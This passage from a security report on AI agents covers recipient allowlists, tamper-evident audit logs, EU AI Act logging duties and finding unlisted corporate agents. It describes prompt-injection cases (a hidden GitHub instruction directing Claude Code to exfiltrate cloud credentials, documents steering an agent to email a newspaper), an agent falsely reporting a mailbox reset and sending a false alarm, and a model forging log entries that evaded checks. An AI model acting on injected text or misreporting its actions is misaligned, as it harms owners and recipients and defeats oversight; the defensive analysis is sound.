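An owner can restrict recipients to a fixed list or let the model judge each case. Ordinary software can enforce a list, so even a persuasive email from an attacker can't make the agent send a salary spreadsheet to an address that isn't on it. The owner can also read the list to see in advance where messages can go.

A list of approved recipients blocks legitimate messages to new people, such as a caterer, and has to be kept up to date. One entry can cover many people. For example, `team@` might forward to 40 colleagues, including one who started yesterday. A list also doesn't stop the agent from sending the wrong thing to the right person. Software can apply a list incorrectly, too. OSV's *CVE-2026-34506* (2026) records a flaw in OpenClaw's Microsoft Teams add-on before version 2026.3.8. If an owner listed the permitted channels but left the sender list empty,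 anyone in those channels could get a reply. This flaw involved a list of senders, but a program could make the same mistake with a list of recipients.

Some of the upkeep can be automated. OpenClaw can define a list of permitted senders as everyone who can currently view a particular Discord channel. When a message arrives, it checks the sender's access through Discord and refuses the sender if that access can't be confirmed. An agent could use the same lookup to identify who would see its reply.

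The argument for judging by context is that the recipient is only part of what makes a disclosure acceptable. Under contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Liu draws on, it also matters whom the information is about, who sends it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. Carla may tell Ruth about an illness as a friend and be upset if the agent mentions it while they are discussing a contract. Liu's rule would allow the agent to mention it because the audience is the same. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites a survey of 300 ChatGPT users in which safeguards such as anonymisation affected people's judgements more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. A list of names can't record that a caterer may be told that someone has a nut allergy but not who.

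Models don't make these judgements reliably. Liu cites CIMemories, which tests whether models share remembered information only where it fits the task. Violations accumulated as the models did more tasks. An agent that sends 20 messages a day and misjudges 1% of them makes a mistake every five days on average. An attacker can also supply a false context, as the researcher did when he told Jarvis that he was working on a project with Danny.

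The two methods work better together if the model can only narrow what the list allows. The model may withhold something that seems out of place, but the owner must approve any new recipient and any new kind of information for an existing one. The owner will have to answer some unnecessary questions, but the model's mistakes within these limits will reach only people the owner has already approved. This is much less dangerous than letting the model choose any recipient.

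### Protecting people's reliance on the agent

A perfect record of recipients doesn't protect their trust in the agent's messages. When Ash sent its contacts a false emergency, it disclosed no secrets but lost some of that trust. People who have received one false alarm may ignore the next warning, even if it is true.

The owner can reduce the damage by telling recipients what the agent's messages can and can't commit the owner to. Ruth might tell the caterer that the agent may confirm guest numbers but that she will always phone to cancel or to change a payment. Then, even if every technical protection fails and an attacker uses the agent to send a cancellation, the caterer has a reason to doubt it.

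It also helps to give the agent a separate account, named so that recipients know they are dealing with an agent. The old Clawdbot documentation describes an optional prefix, such as "[from telegram]", for messages that cross from one service to another. The prefix shows which service the request came from, but not who made it or whether Ruth approved the wording.

These are possible entries for Ruth's agent.

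| Recipient | Identified by | May receive | May act on without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Phone number | Items from the group and her private chat | Times and places |
| Group chat | Membership when the agent sends | Items that every current member has seen | Times and places |
| Caterer | Order address | Date, numbers, allergies without names | Changes of up to five guests |
| Anyone else | Not applicable | Nothing until Ruth approves | Nothing |

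Ordinary access records don't include the last column. Ruth can't fill it in alone, because it is accurate only if the recipients know about it.

### The five questions for recipient trust

1. Which property matters most? Confidentiality for the information, and integrity for the record that protects it, since one wrong audience label can expose a secret without any sign of a fault. For people's reliance, integrity comes first: the message has to be one that the owner would stand behind.

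2. Can a loss be undone? A disclosure can't. The owner can correct a false message, preferably by phone, because a correction from the same account gives recipients no better reason to believe it. Their confidence may take much longer to return.

3. Can access be withdrawn? The owner can remove a recipient or a grant, and in Liu's design this takes effect at the next call to the model. The person keeps what they have already received. Reliance has no off switch, so an owner who retires an agent has to tell the people it used to write to.

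4. Who can alter the asset? The owner, anyone who can edit the agent's settings or memory, and the administrators of a group, who can change its audience by adding a member. Whoever records that two accounts belong to the same person can also give one of them the other's access. Recipients' confidence is open to anyone who can get the agent to send a message.

5. Does the agent need the thing itself, or only the effect of using it? It needs to know whether a particular person may receive a particular item, and separate software can answer that without showing it the owner's whole address book. It rarely needs the owner's full authority either. An agent that arranges meetings can write from its own account and commit the owner to a time. One that negotiates a price does have to speak for the owner, and there the owner can set a limit and tell the other side that no deal is final until they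 confirm it themselves.

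## Audit logs: checking whether a person approved every external email

Suppose the caterer receives an order for 50 guests from Ruth's agent, and Ruth says she never approved it. The email proves that the order came from the agent's account, but not that Ruth agreed to it. To settle this, they need an audit log, the stored records that people can use later to work out what the agent did and who permitted it.

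An audit log needs more than the agent's own account of events. Ash reported resetting a mailbox that was in fact untouched, and a log built from Ash's messages would have contained the same error. The log has to stay accurate when the agent is faulty or an attacker is steering it, so it needs protection from the agent as well as from outsiders.

A log can also hold private material that the owner never sees. The message stream of an agent like OpenClaw typically includes tool results that may never appear in the chat, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026). The credentials stolen in the Cursor incident came from stored records like these.

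### Turning a promise into a claim someone can check

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through the invented case of a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this claim as it stands, because it doesn't give a period, define approval or name the records that would count as evidence.

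Zhao rewrites it as the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. The policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant covering the email before the agent sends it. A grant is a permission from an authorisation server, a program separate from the agent that records who may do what. Each grant names the recipient and gives the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, which changes if the file does.

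The evidence comes from three logs. The agent writes one, the authorisation server records grants in another, and the firm's mail gateway lists deliveries in the third. (The mail gateway is the server that all the firm's external email passes through, and has nothing to do with OpenClaw's gateway.)

A single email that definitely broke the policy contradicts the claim. To support the claim, an auditor has to show that the records cover every relevant email and that each email complied. If the auditor can neither contradict nor support the claim, it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

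The new claim is narrower than the firm's promise because it leaves out emails without attachments. The agent could paste salary figures into the body of such an email without affecting the verdict. A client worried about that should ask the firm for a wider claim.

### Four emails in three logs

| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Mail gateway's log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
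| tx-19 | Names grant g-5531 | Approval of g-5531 for the same recipient and file | Delivery of the same file to the same recipient | Complied |
| tx-23 | Confirmation in the chat window, no grant | Complete, with no matching grant | Delivery to `press@example.net` | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | No grant | Missing for that hour | Can't show approval | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivery from the agent's account | Undecidable |

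For tx-19, the server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email three seconds later, and the gateway logged the delivery one second after that. The recipient and the file's hash are the same in all three entries.

Two days later, the agent sent email tx-23 after the same user had apparently confirmed it in the chat window. The server's log contains no grant for it. If that log is complete, the email broke P-7 and the firm's claim about March is false, even if the agent handled every other email correctly.

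No surviving record contains a grant for tx-31 either, but the server's log for that hour disappeared during a storage migration, so someone may have approved the email. A missing grant is evidence of a violation only if the log would have contained any grant that was made. The auditor can still criticise the firm for losing the log, as a separate finding.

The gateway's log lists four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log lists only three, even though it passes its signature and tampering checks. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. P-7 applies only to the agent's emails, so the auditor can't reach a verdict without knowing who sent the fourth. The firm could avoid this problem in future by having the gateway record which program sends each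 message.

That change would also strengthen the verdict on tx-23. Only the agent's own log links that email to the agent, and Zhao assumes that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of the log but never invent any. That assumption is reasonable when a false entry would only incriminate them, but less safe if an employee who can edit the log has sent a file to the press and wants to blame the agent.

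Zhao constructed these records for teaching and has not tested the method on a real deployment, so the case doesn't show how often such gaps occur.

### A click in a chat window and a grant

Both tx-19 and tx-23 had some sign of human approval. The confirmation for tx-23 shows that someone using a particular account clicked a button at 15:40 on 6 March. The agent's interface wrote that entry, and nothing outside the agent confirms what the person agreed to.

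Suppose a user clicks yes when the chat window asks, "Send the summary to our lawyer?", but the agent, misled by text in a document, sends the whole folder to a newspaper. The log would contain a genuine confirmation next to an email that nobody approved. A grant that specified the lawyer's address and the summary's hash wouldn't cover that email. If the mail gateway checked grants before delivering anything, as Zhao recommends, it could block the email as well as expose it. Muruaga's single-use approvals likewise cover one exact action.

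A confirmation can also come from the wrong person. A stranger approved Ash's reset, but a log of confirmations would have made it look properly approved.

An Internet Engineering Task Force draft standard on agent identity, which Zhao cites, also treats confirmations as insufficient by themselves. However, its minimum log fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields would show that the agent sent an email, but not to whom.

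A grant doesn't prove that the person opened the file or understood what they were approving. Asking about every email separately could create more prompts that people stop reading, so P-7 lets one grant list several documents for the same recipient. The person can review them together, and an auditor can still check each email against the list.

### How a hash chain works

A hash chain makes it harder to change a log after it is written. Each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry's contents and on the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing one entry changes its fingerprint and all the later ones.

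Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. A much weaker function is enough to show how the chain works. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by three, adds the number of the file the agent sent, and keeps the last two digits.

| Entry | File sent | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
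| 1 | 14 | 00 | 3 × 0 + 14 = 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 62 | 14 | 3 × 14 + 62 = 104 | 04 |
| 3 | 35 | 04 | 3 × 4 + 35 = 47 | 47 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to file 26 to hide that the agent sent file 62. The entry's fingerprint should now be 68, because 3 × 14 + 26 = 68. If the forger updates the fingerprint in entry 2 to match, entry 3 still lists the previous fingerprint as 04, and the mismatch reveals the change.

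A more careful forger would also recalculate entry 3 as 3 × 68 + 35 = 239, which gives 39. The log is now consistent from start to finish, and the only sign of the forgery is that it ends in 39 instead of 47. Nobody will notice unless someone outside the forger's control wrote down 47. This outside record is called a checkpoint. The firm in Zhao's case had signed and chained its agent's log, but no outside party held a checkpoint, so the checks couldn't rule out a complete rewrite.

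### What a chain can't detect

Suppose the agent sends file 62 but never logs it. The log contains file 14, with fingerprint 14, and file 35, with fingerprint 77 (3 × 14 + 35). Both fingerprints are correct, so checking them doesn't reveal the missing entry. An outside checkpoint of 77 doesn't reveal it either, because it matches the log the agent wrote.

The chain protects the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed its entries. Zhao proves that no amount of signing or chaining can also establish completeness, meaning that every action has an entry. For example, an agent might send two approved emails in one month, then in another month send two approved emails and an unapproved one that it leaves out of the log. The two logs would be identical, so an auditor who reads only the log can't tell whether the agent complied.

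Zhao supports this with an experiment in which a hash chain caught none of 28 false records and a log kept elsewhere caught all of them. The experiment comes from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the records that agent software keeps about itself. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding tool, and then made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out a reply from the model. In the other 14, it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain correctly passed its checks all 28 times, since nobody altered the entries after aider wrote them.

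The researchers also kept a second log, which they call a ledger, outside the tool. It recorded everything that passed between the tool and the model, as well as the programs that ran and the files that changed. They compared the two logs, counting anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the tool's log as a fabrication. The comparison exposed all 28 false records.

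It was also their easiest test, because they knew what they had falsified. For a harder test, the researchers used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5 and fixed the comparison rules before any of the records existed. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. On the 84 unaltered records, the check for fabricated text raised no false alarms, and the check for omissions found real gaps in 15.

All those gaps came from SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent that the researchers ran without modification. It accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of its 28 logs in that set of runs were missing tool calls that the model had made. An ordinary design choice can therefore make a log incomplete, without an attacker or any attempt to deceive.

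Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second log. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, the model that best distinguished altered logs from originals noticed 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, noticed 37% of the changes and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals.

### Where the second log should be

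The ledger worked because everything the coding tools did had to pass through it. Outgoing email similarly passes through a mail gateway. Someone who runs a personal agent may not have a gateway, but the email provider keeps its own record, which is how Ash's owner found the mailbox intact. But the Sent folder isn't an independent record if the agent can delete sent messages.

The second log also has to record the effect of an action, not just the conversation. In another test, the researchers changed the result of a failed software test to a pass before it reached the model or the tool's log. The ledger's copy of the conversation then contained the same false result. The operating system's report of how the test had ended exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. An email agent could similarly mistakenly record that it had sent a message to the lawyer, while the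 gateway's log would show where the message actually went.

Someone who knows the comparison rules may find a way around them. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and asked it to add undetectable fabrications to 100 records. It succeeded in 35 by copying genuine sentences from elsewhere in the same record, because the check tested only whether the model had ever produced that text. The researchers then changed one line of the check so that each genuine sentence counted only once, and all 50 attempts in a second round failed.

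These were coding tasks lasting seven minutes at most, so the detection rates may not carry over to an agent that runs for months. The need for a second log extends beyond these tasks. The researchers had a language model inspect the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A model from another company gave the same result.

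### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a working prototype that combines a detailed log with outside checkpoints. For each action, it records:

- the tool and arguments that the model proposed
- which policy checks ran, and their results
- who approved the action, what the request for approval said and when they answered
- the exact command or request that ran
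- what changed as a result
- which documents and earlier results the agent had used
- the versions of the agent, tools and skills
- which other agent, if any, had delegated the work

The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because reasoning differs so much between models. The approval field is only as reliable as what the agent's software writes in it. The researchers recommend a signature that ties a person to the specific action. Without one, the recorder would store the inadequate confirmation for tx-23 unchanged.

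The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and groups them into batches, usually of 100. Within a batch, it combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and it lets an auditor confirm that an entry belongs to a batch of 100 by checking about seven fingerprints instead of all of them. If M is the batch's final fingerprint and H is the hash function, the recorder calculates a checkpoint R for batch number t:

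Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

The symbol ‖ means the recorder joins the two values before hashing them. Each checkpoint depends on the one before, so deleting a whole batch leaves a visible break. The log entries stay private, but the recorder publishes the checkpoints on a public blockchain, where the agent's operator can't change them.

The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions and measured how often each version of the system noticed.

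| Tampering | Chain only | Chain and batches | With published checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two conflicting histories | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% means nine positions out of ten. A plain chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry depended on it. The main reason to keep the checkpoints elsewhere is to guard against a forger who recalculates everything on the machine, which the test didn't cover.

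The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, logging would take about half a second and five megabytes a day. Publishing checkpoints for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a cheap blockchain network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. These costs are estimates based on assumed fees, and most of the test entries were synthetic.

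Bindschaedler and colleagues state six limits:

1. The recorder can't log actions that bypass it.
2. Once an attacker controls the machine, new entries may be false.
3. If the operator loses the stored contents, the checkpoint proves only that a log existed.
4. Communication outside the recorded tool calls leaves no trace.
5. When the blockchain is unavailable, entries have no outside checkpoint.
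6. An operator can deliberately delay publishing one.

The first limit matters most for the firm's claim, because even a perfect flight recorder could be missing the fourth email. The last two matter more for an agent that acts rarely than the researchers' figures suggest. Those figures assume one action per second, which fills a batch of 100 in under two minutes. A personal agent that acts 50 times a day would take two days to fill a batch, and until then an attacker could rewrite the unpublished entries. Its owner should publish checkpoints at fixed times instead of waiting for each batch to fill.

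Most owners don't need a blockchain. The researchers say storage that prevents overwriting is enough for internal audits, and that two companies could agree on a timestamping service. A small firm could email the latest fingerprint to its accountant every evening. A blockchain is useful when the parties to a dispute have no third party they both trust.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks, monitor a product after its sale and oversee its operation.

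The requirement doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the Annex III uses include employment, education and credit assessment. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

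An agent isn't high-risk just because it can email documents, but it probably would be if the firm used it to rank job applicants. These duties don't cover Ruth's dinner arrangements in any case, because the definition of a deployer in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* excludes personal, non-professional use.

The Act also requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period. Six months may be too short to settle a dispute. A firm that deleted its logs after six months would lose the evidence about tx-23 in early September, so an audit in October could not use it.

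Logs that meet the requirements of Article 12 may not show whether a person approved an email. The article lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and these include the identity of the people who verified the results. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't meet the article's requirements in high-risk work, because they leave out how people exercised oversight. That is an interpretation, not a ruling. Technical standards could make the requirement more specific, but according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only the one on quality management had appeared by October 2026.

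### Full records and privacy

A more detailed log helps an investigator but exposes more if it leaks. OpenClaw's transcripts contain private messages, and its gateway logs can include errors and web addresses.

OpenClaw masks text that looks like a key before writing it to disk. In July 2026, owners could turn this off. For longer secrets, that version kept the first six and last four characters, which let an owner see which key had leaked without exposing all of it. By September, OpenClaw described masking as always on.

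Owners can add their own patterns, for example to mask internal web addresses. In the July version, however, custom patterns replaced the built-in ones, so adding a single pattern could have stopped OpenClaw from masking ordinary keys. Owners can check this by pasting a realistic fake key into a chat and looking for it in the transcript.

Masking works for keys because they have a recognisable format, but it won't catch Carla's news about her job or a diagnosis in a medical letter. Masking more text can hide details an auditor needs. An auditor couldn't have reached a verdict on tx-23, for example, if the log had hidden the recipient.

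Recording a file's hash instead of the file often solves this. The three logs in Zhao's case show which file the agent sent without containing any of it. Hashing doesn't protect short, predictable data, such as Social Security numbers. There are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so a computer can quickly hash them all and find the match.

It is better to keep audit records longer than message transcripts. To check P-7, an auditor needs the sender, recipient, file hash, time and grant, but not the text of any message. To find out why the agent sent tx-23 to the press, an investigator would probably need the transcript, which might contain a malicious instruction. If the firm deletes transcripts after 60 days and discovers the email in June, it can prove the violation but may never learn the cause. For most firms, though, keeping years of private correspondence is a greater danger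 than not learning the cause.

These are possible inventory entries for a firm like Zhao's.

| Log | Contents | Who can read it | Who can delete entries | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions, copied to another machine | Tool, recipient, file hash, time, grant | Auditor, office manager | Nobody before expiry | Two years |
| Grants | Approver, recipient, file hash, time | Auditor, identity team | Identity team | Two years |
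| Mail deliveries | Recipient, file hash, time, sending program | Auditor, IT staff | IT staff | Two years |
| Session transcripts | Messages, file contents, tool output | The agent's account, its administrator | The agent's account, its administrator | 60 days, or until an investigation ends |

The inventory should also give the date someone last compared the agent's log with the mail gateway's, because omissions will go unnoticed if nobody compares the two.

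Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each log entry with its own key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand can receive three keys and decrypt only those entries. Tool names and times stay unencrypted, and these alone can reveal a lot about someone's habits.

Deleting one person's data from such a log is harder. The recorder derives each entry's key from a key for the whole batch, so a destroyed entry key can be derived again while the batch key exists. The batch key can itself be regenerated from a master secret. The operator would have to deal with all three, after re-encrypting the other 99 entries to keep them readable. The researchers don't promise that this would satisfy data protection law.

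### The five questions for audit logs

1. Which property matters most? Integrity, together with completeness, for the record of actions and approvals. For transcripts, confidentiality matters about as much. Availability is easy to neglect until someone needs the log: a routine storage migration was enough to make tx-31 undecidable.

2. Can a loss be undone? The owner can restore a deleted log from a copy on another machine. Nobody can restore an entry that the agent's software never wrote, although the email provider or the recipient may have part of the evidence. A leaked transcript stays leaked.

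3. Can access be withdrawn? The owner can stop a person or program from reading the log, but not from keeping what they have already copied. People often send logs to a software company when they ask for help, so OpenClaw recommends sending the output of `openclaw status --all`, which masks secrets, instead of the raw files.

4. Who can alter the asset? The software that writes it, administrators, and any program with write access to the files. In all four OpenClaw-style agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the checks on file access ran with the same privileges as the part that handles incoming text. An agent that can edit its own transcripts belongs on the list, along with anyone who can steer it.

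5. Does the agent need the log itself, or only the effect of using it? It needs the recent conversation to carry on with a task, but seldom last month's. For the record of its actions, it needs only to have entries added, and a separate program can do that without letting it read or change the old ones. An agent that investigates incidents does have to read logs. It can work on a masked, read-only copy, with no way to send email while it does so, because the log may contain the same malicious text that caused the incident.

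## Agents nobody listed: one company's count of 18,000

The owner of a single OpenClaw installation can list what it holds because it has one gateway, which the owner set up. In a large company, thousands of people can install an agent or connect one to a work account, so the security team has to find the agents before it can list what they hold or use audit logs to check what they did.

### The count

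Columbus (2026), in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, reports that an unnamed Fortune 500 company had approved 300 AI agents. In August 2026, it turned on agent discovery from the security company CrowdStrike and found 18,000 on its endpoints, the laptops and other devices that connect to its network. CrowdStrike opened a keynote in September with these results and used them to introduce Falcon Guardian, the product it sells for finding and controlling agents.

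The 18,000 included the coding tools Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Kiro. CrowdStrike's launch announcement doesn't define an agent or explain whether two copies of the same tool count once or twice. Techzine's *CrowdStrike Falcon update makes the endpoint the hub for AI security* reports that CrowdStrike detected just over 1,800 different AI applications across all its customers, in nearly 160 million installations. One customer is unlikely to have had ten times as many different applications, so the 18,000 probably refers to installations.

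It is less clear what the 300 were. If 6,000 developers each had three coding tools, a scan would find 18,000 installations of three products, and the company might have approved all three. CrowdStrike wouldn't tell Columbus how many of the other 17,700 were shadow AI, meaning AI that an organisation doesn't see or control. The figures don't show that employees hid 17,700 agents.

It is still sensible for an asset inventory to count installations, because approving a product doesn't show what each copy can access. Claude Code on one laptop may have the keys to a test server, while the copy on the next desk can reach customer records.

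CrowdStrike also told investors that companies have roughly 90 agents per employee, citing unnamed outside research. At that ratio, a company with 18,000 agents would have 200 employees, far too few for almost any company of this size. Either the two figures measure different things or the scan missed most of the agents.

Other cases have smaller gaps. CrowdStrike describes one customer that had listed 150 agents but had more than 500, and another that had approved none but had more than 70. CrowdStrike also says its consultants have yet to find an organisation with an accurate inventory of its AI tools, which is believable. But it chose these examples to advertise a service for finding hidden AI, so they don't show how large the gap is at a typical company.

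### How the scan worked and where it stopped

The customer already ran CrowdStrike's sensor, a program that monitors the processes and files on a device, so it only had to switch on the new feature. All 18,000 agents appeared on the first day. According to CrowdStrike (2026), the sensor lists running and dormant agents on Windows and macOS, along with who deployed each one and its security status.

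Recognising an agent takes some judgement. Straiker, another security company, lists clues such as a running process, a Docker image or saved conversations. A process called `node` is weak evidence, because many ordinary programs run under that name. An application carrying its developer's expected digital signature is much stronger evidence. A leftover settings folder shows only that the tool was once there. An inventory should therefore record why the scan flagged each agent, so that someone can check the doubtful ones.

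The scan also did not cover every system. CrowdStrike's product page still lists discovery on cloud workloads, Linux, Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many servers) and managed AI platforms as "coming soon". But CrowdStrike's launch-day blog post (2026) lists Linux as supported, so a company with Linux machines should test this before relying on it. NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian*, a note from an analyst firm that works with technology vendors, describes the coverage as managed Windows and macOS devices, meaning those the customer administers, so an agent on an employee's own laptop would not appear.

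### Four ways to find agents

| Method | Agents it misses | Asset classes it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning machines | Those in cloud services or on personal devices | Host access; credentials, private files and logs on the machine |
| Reading identity and token records | Those using an employee's login or a shared key | Channel accounts, credentials, private files in connected services |
| Watching network traffic | Those running on another company's servers or a home connection | Channel accounts in use, private files on their way out |
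| Asking staff | Those that people have forgotten, don't recognise or would rather not mention | Recipient trust; channel accounts that staff have connected |

A scan reveals the most about host access because it examines the machine itself. It can also find keys. CrowdStrike's *Secure Shadow AI at the Control Plane with Falcon for IT* (2026) describes a related tool that searches for the keys and tokens AI software depends on.

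Identity records can reveal agents that never touch a company device. When an employee connects an agent at home to the company's mail, the mail service normally issues a token and records which application received it and what it may do. These records don't reveal an agent that signs in as the employee. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that agents built inside customer databases and project trackers often run on employee credentials and go undetected by both endpoint and identity controls. To find those agents, the security team has to check each service's own list of automations.

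An agent that uses an outside model has to contact the provider, and a company can log that traffic. But an employee chatting with the same provider may produce traffic to the same address, and encryption hides the contents unless the company decrypts them. NAND Research notes that products based on network traffic cover more of the cloud than an endpoint sensor does but can't observe what an agent does on a device. CrowdStrike's consultants often found that web filtering had hidden the extent of unapproved use, so a company that blocks AI websites still needs to look for it.

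Only people can explain what an agent is for and which clients rely on its messages. Dashlane, which sells a password manager, surveyed 3,000 workers and 800 IT and security leaders for *Misplaced Trust* and found that employees give agents access to work accounts, often without IT knowing. Some would presumably mention it if asked, but others have a reason not to, since Columbus links hidden AI use to fear of layoffs. A software update can also add an agent to an approved product without its users realising. Staff will probably answer more honestly if the company promises not to punish them and lets them keep agents that pass a review.

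Comparing the results of two methods gives a rough estimate of how many agents both missed. Suppose a scan finds 200 agents, token records list 150, and 100 appear in both. The scan found 100 of the 150 agents in the token records, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the company's agents, the total is 200 ÷ ⅔ = 300. The two methods together found 250, so both missed about 50.

This estimate assumes that being in one list doesn't affect an agent's chance of being in the other. But an agent that sits inside a customer database and uses an employee's login is hard to find by either method, so the real total is probably above 300.

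### Dormant agents that keep their access

An inventory can include agents that nobody uses anymore. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on an October study in which Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in the previous 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180.

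Some of these agents were only idle between scheduled runs. An agent that prepares a quarterly report would look dormant under the 60-day test for about the last month of every quarter, but it would never look dormant under the 180-day test. The 44% is therefore the safer estimate of abandoned agents, although it could still include an agent that runs once a year.

Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents, or roughly 19% of all agents examined (0.76 × 0.25), through unsigned webhooks. These are web addresses that start an agent without checking who sent the request. In some cases, an outsider needed only the address. Once started, an agent has whatever access its stored credentials allow, and 19% of agents had keys or tokens in their settings that never expired.

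Arrakis also found that 70% of agents connected to at least one sensitive service, and that 99.4% of those had no verified protection against data loss on the connection. The second figure may be less serious than it sounds, because connections without verified protection may still be protected, and Arrakis's definition of a sensitive service is broad enough to include marketing platforms. The sample consists of Arrakis's own customers, who may not be typical.

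Tal Baron, who runs Arrakis, says the access is left in place because "in most companies nobody owns it". An employee who leaves a project has no reason to remove an agent that isn't causing trouble, and nobody else knows whether removing it would break something.

### How agents log in

*AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a November survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. Postman, which ran the survey, makes tools for building APIs, the interfaces programs use to call one another.

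| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Have agents calling their APIs in production | A quarter |
| Haven't worked out how agents' credentials and identity should work | About 40% |
| Let agents use the same credentials as any other program | About 30% |
| Give every agent its own identity | About a third |
| Have no formal process for managing agents | A third |
| Keep a list of their agents | Under a quarter |
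| Have a process for retiring an agent | 9% |

The last two figures may partly reflect companies with no agents to list or retire, since only a quarter had agents calling their APIs in production. If the 9% covers all respondents, at most about a third of the companies with agents in production have a retirement process.

Shared credentials make several of the earlier protections harder to use. The agent appears in the identity records as a familiar program, so it doesn't stand out. If it misbehaves, cancelling its key also cuts off everything else that uses that key, which gives the company a reason to delay.

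Good organisation doesn't seem to prevent agents from sharing credentials. Postman found that companies that design their APIs before the software around them were more likely to keep an inventory, name an owner for each agent and give it its own identity. But 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that don't work this way at all. They also run many more agents, which may explain the difference. Postman cautions that the survey shows only a correlation, and that respondents from these companies include more executives and directors, who may not know what their teams do every day.

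### Keeping the list accurate

Andrew Obadiaru, head of security at the testing company Cobalt, told Columbus that the first step is to identify the agents and "map them to their effective permissions". That gives an accurate list for one day. Keeping it accurate requires an entry for each agent, like this one for an invented invoice agent, with the record for each of that agent's credentials attached.

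| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner and deputy | Head of accounts; senior bookkeeper | An agent that nobody feels free to remove |
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices to orders | Permissions that nobody can justify or reject |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027 | Access that continues because everyone forgot it |
| Events that trigger a review | New tool, wider permission, change of owner | An approval for an agent that has since changed |
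| Retirement procedure | Steps and the person responsible for each | Working keys after the agent has gone |

The expiry period should be long enough for the agent's schedule, so an agent that runs quarterly needs more than 60 days. When the period ends, the agent should lose its access unless the owner renews it. A reminder alone would have little effect if the owner has left.

A yearly review isn't enough because an agent can change in an afternoon. If someone gives the invoice agent permission to make payments, the owner needs to review the agent that day. The same applies when someone adds a skill or plugin to an agent. In a CrowdStrike demonstration, a hidden instruction in a GitHub discussion told a Claude Code agent to load a skill and send out its Amazon cloud credentials. CrowdStrike's software blocked the theft, and a search then found 12 agents that had used the same skill. A company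 can run that search only if it records which skills each agent uses.

Software can keep part of the entry up to date. In another demonstration, Guardian found an engineer's agent and registered it with CrowdStrike's identity service without anyone enrolling it. This helps catch new agents early, but detecting an agent doesn't establish whether the company wants it. Automatic entries should start as "unreviewed", or employees could mistake registration for approval.

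The order of steps in retiring an agent matters, because deleting the agent first can also delete the settings that show which keys it held.

1. List its credentials, scheduled jobs, webhooks and connections to other agents.
2. Turn off the jobs and webhooks so that nothing can restart it.
3. Cancel its credentials at each service, replacing any that other programs share.
4. Try to use the old access and confirm that it fails.
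5. Save the audit log, and tell people who relied on the agent's messages.
6. Delete the software and stored copies of its data, then mark the entry as retired.

Keeping the retired entry helps if an old key turns up later in a backup.

### Refusing access to unlisted agents

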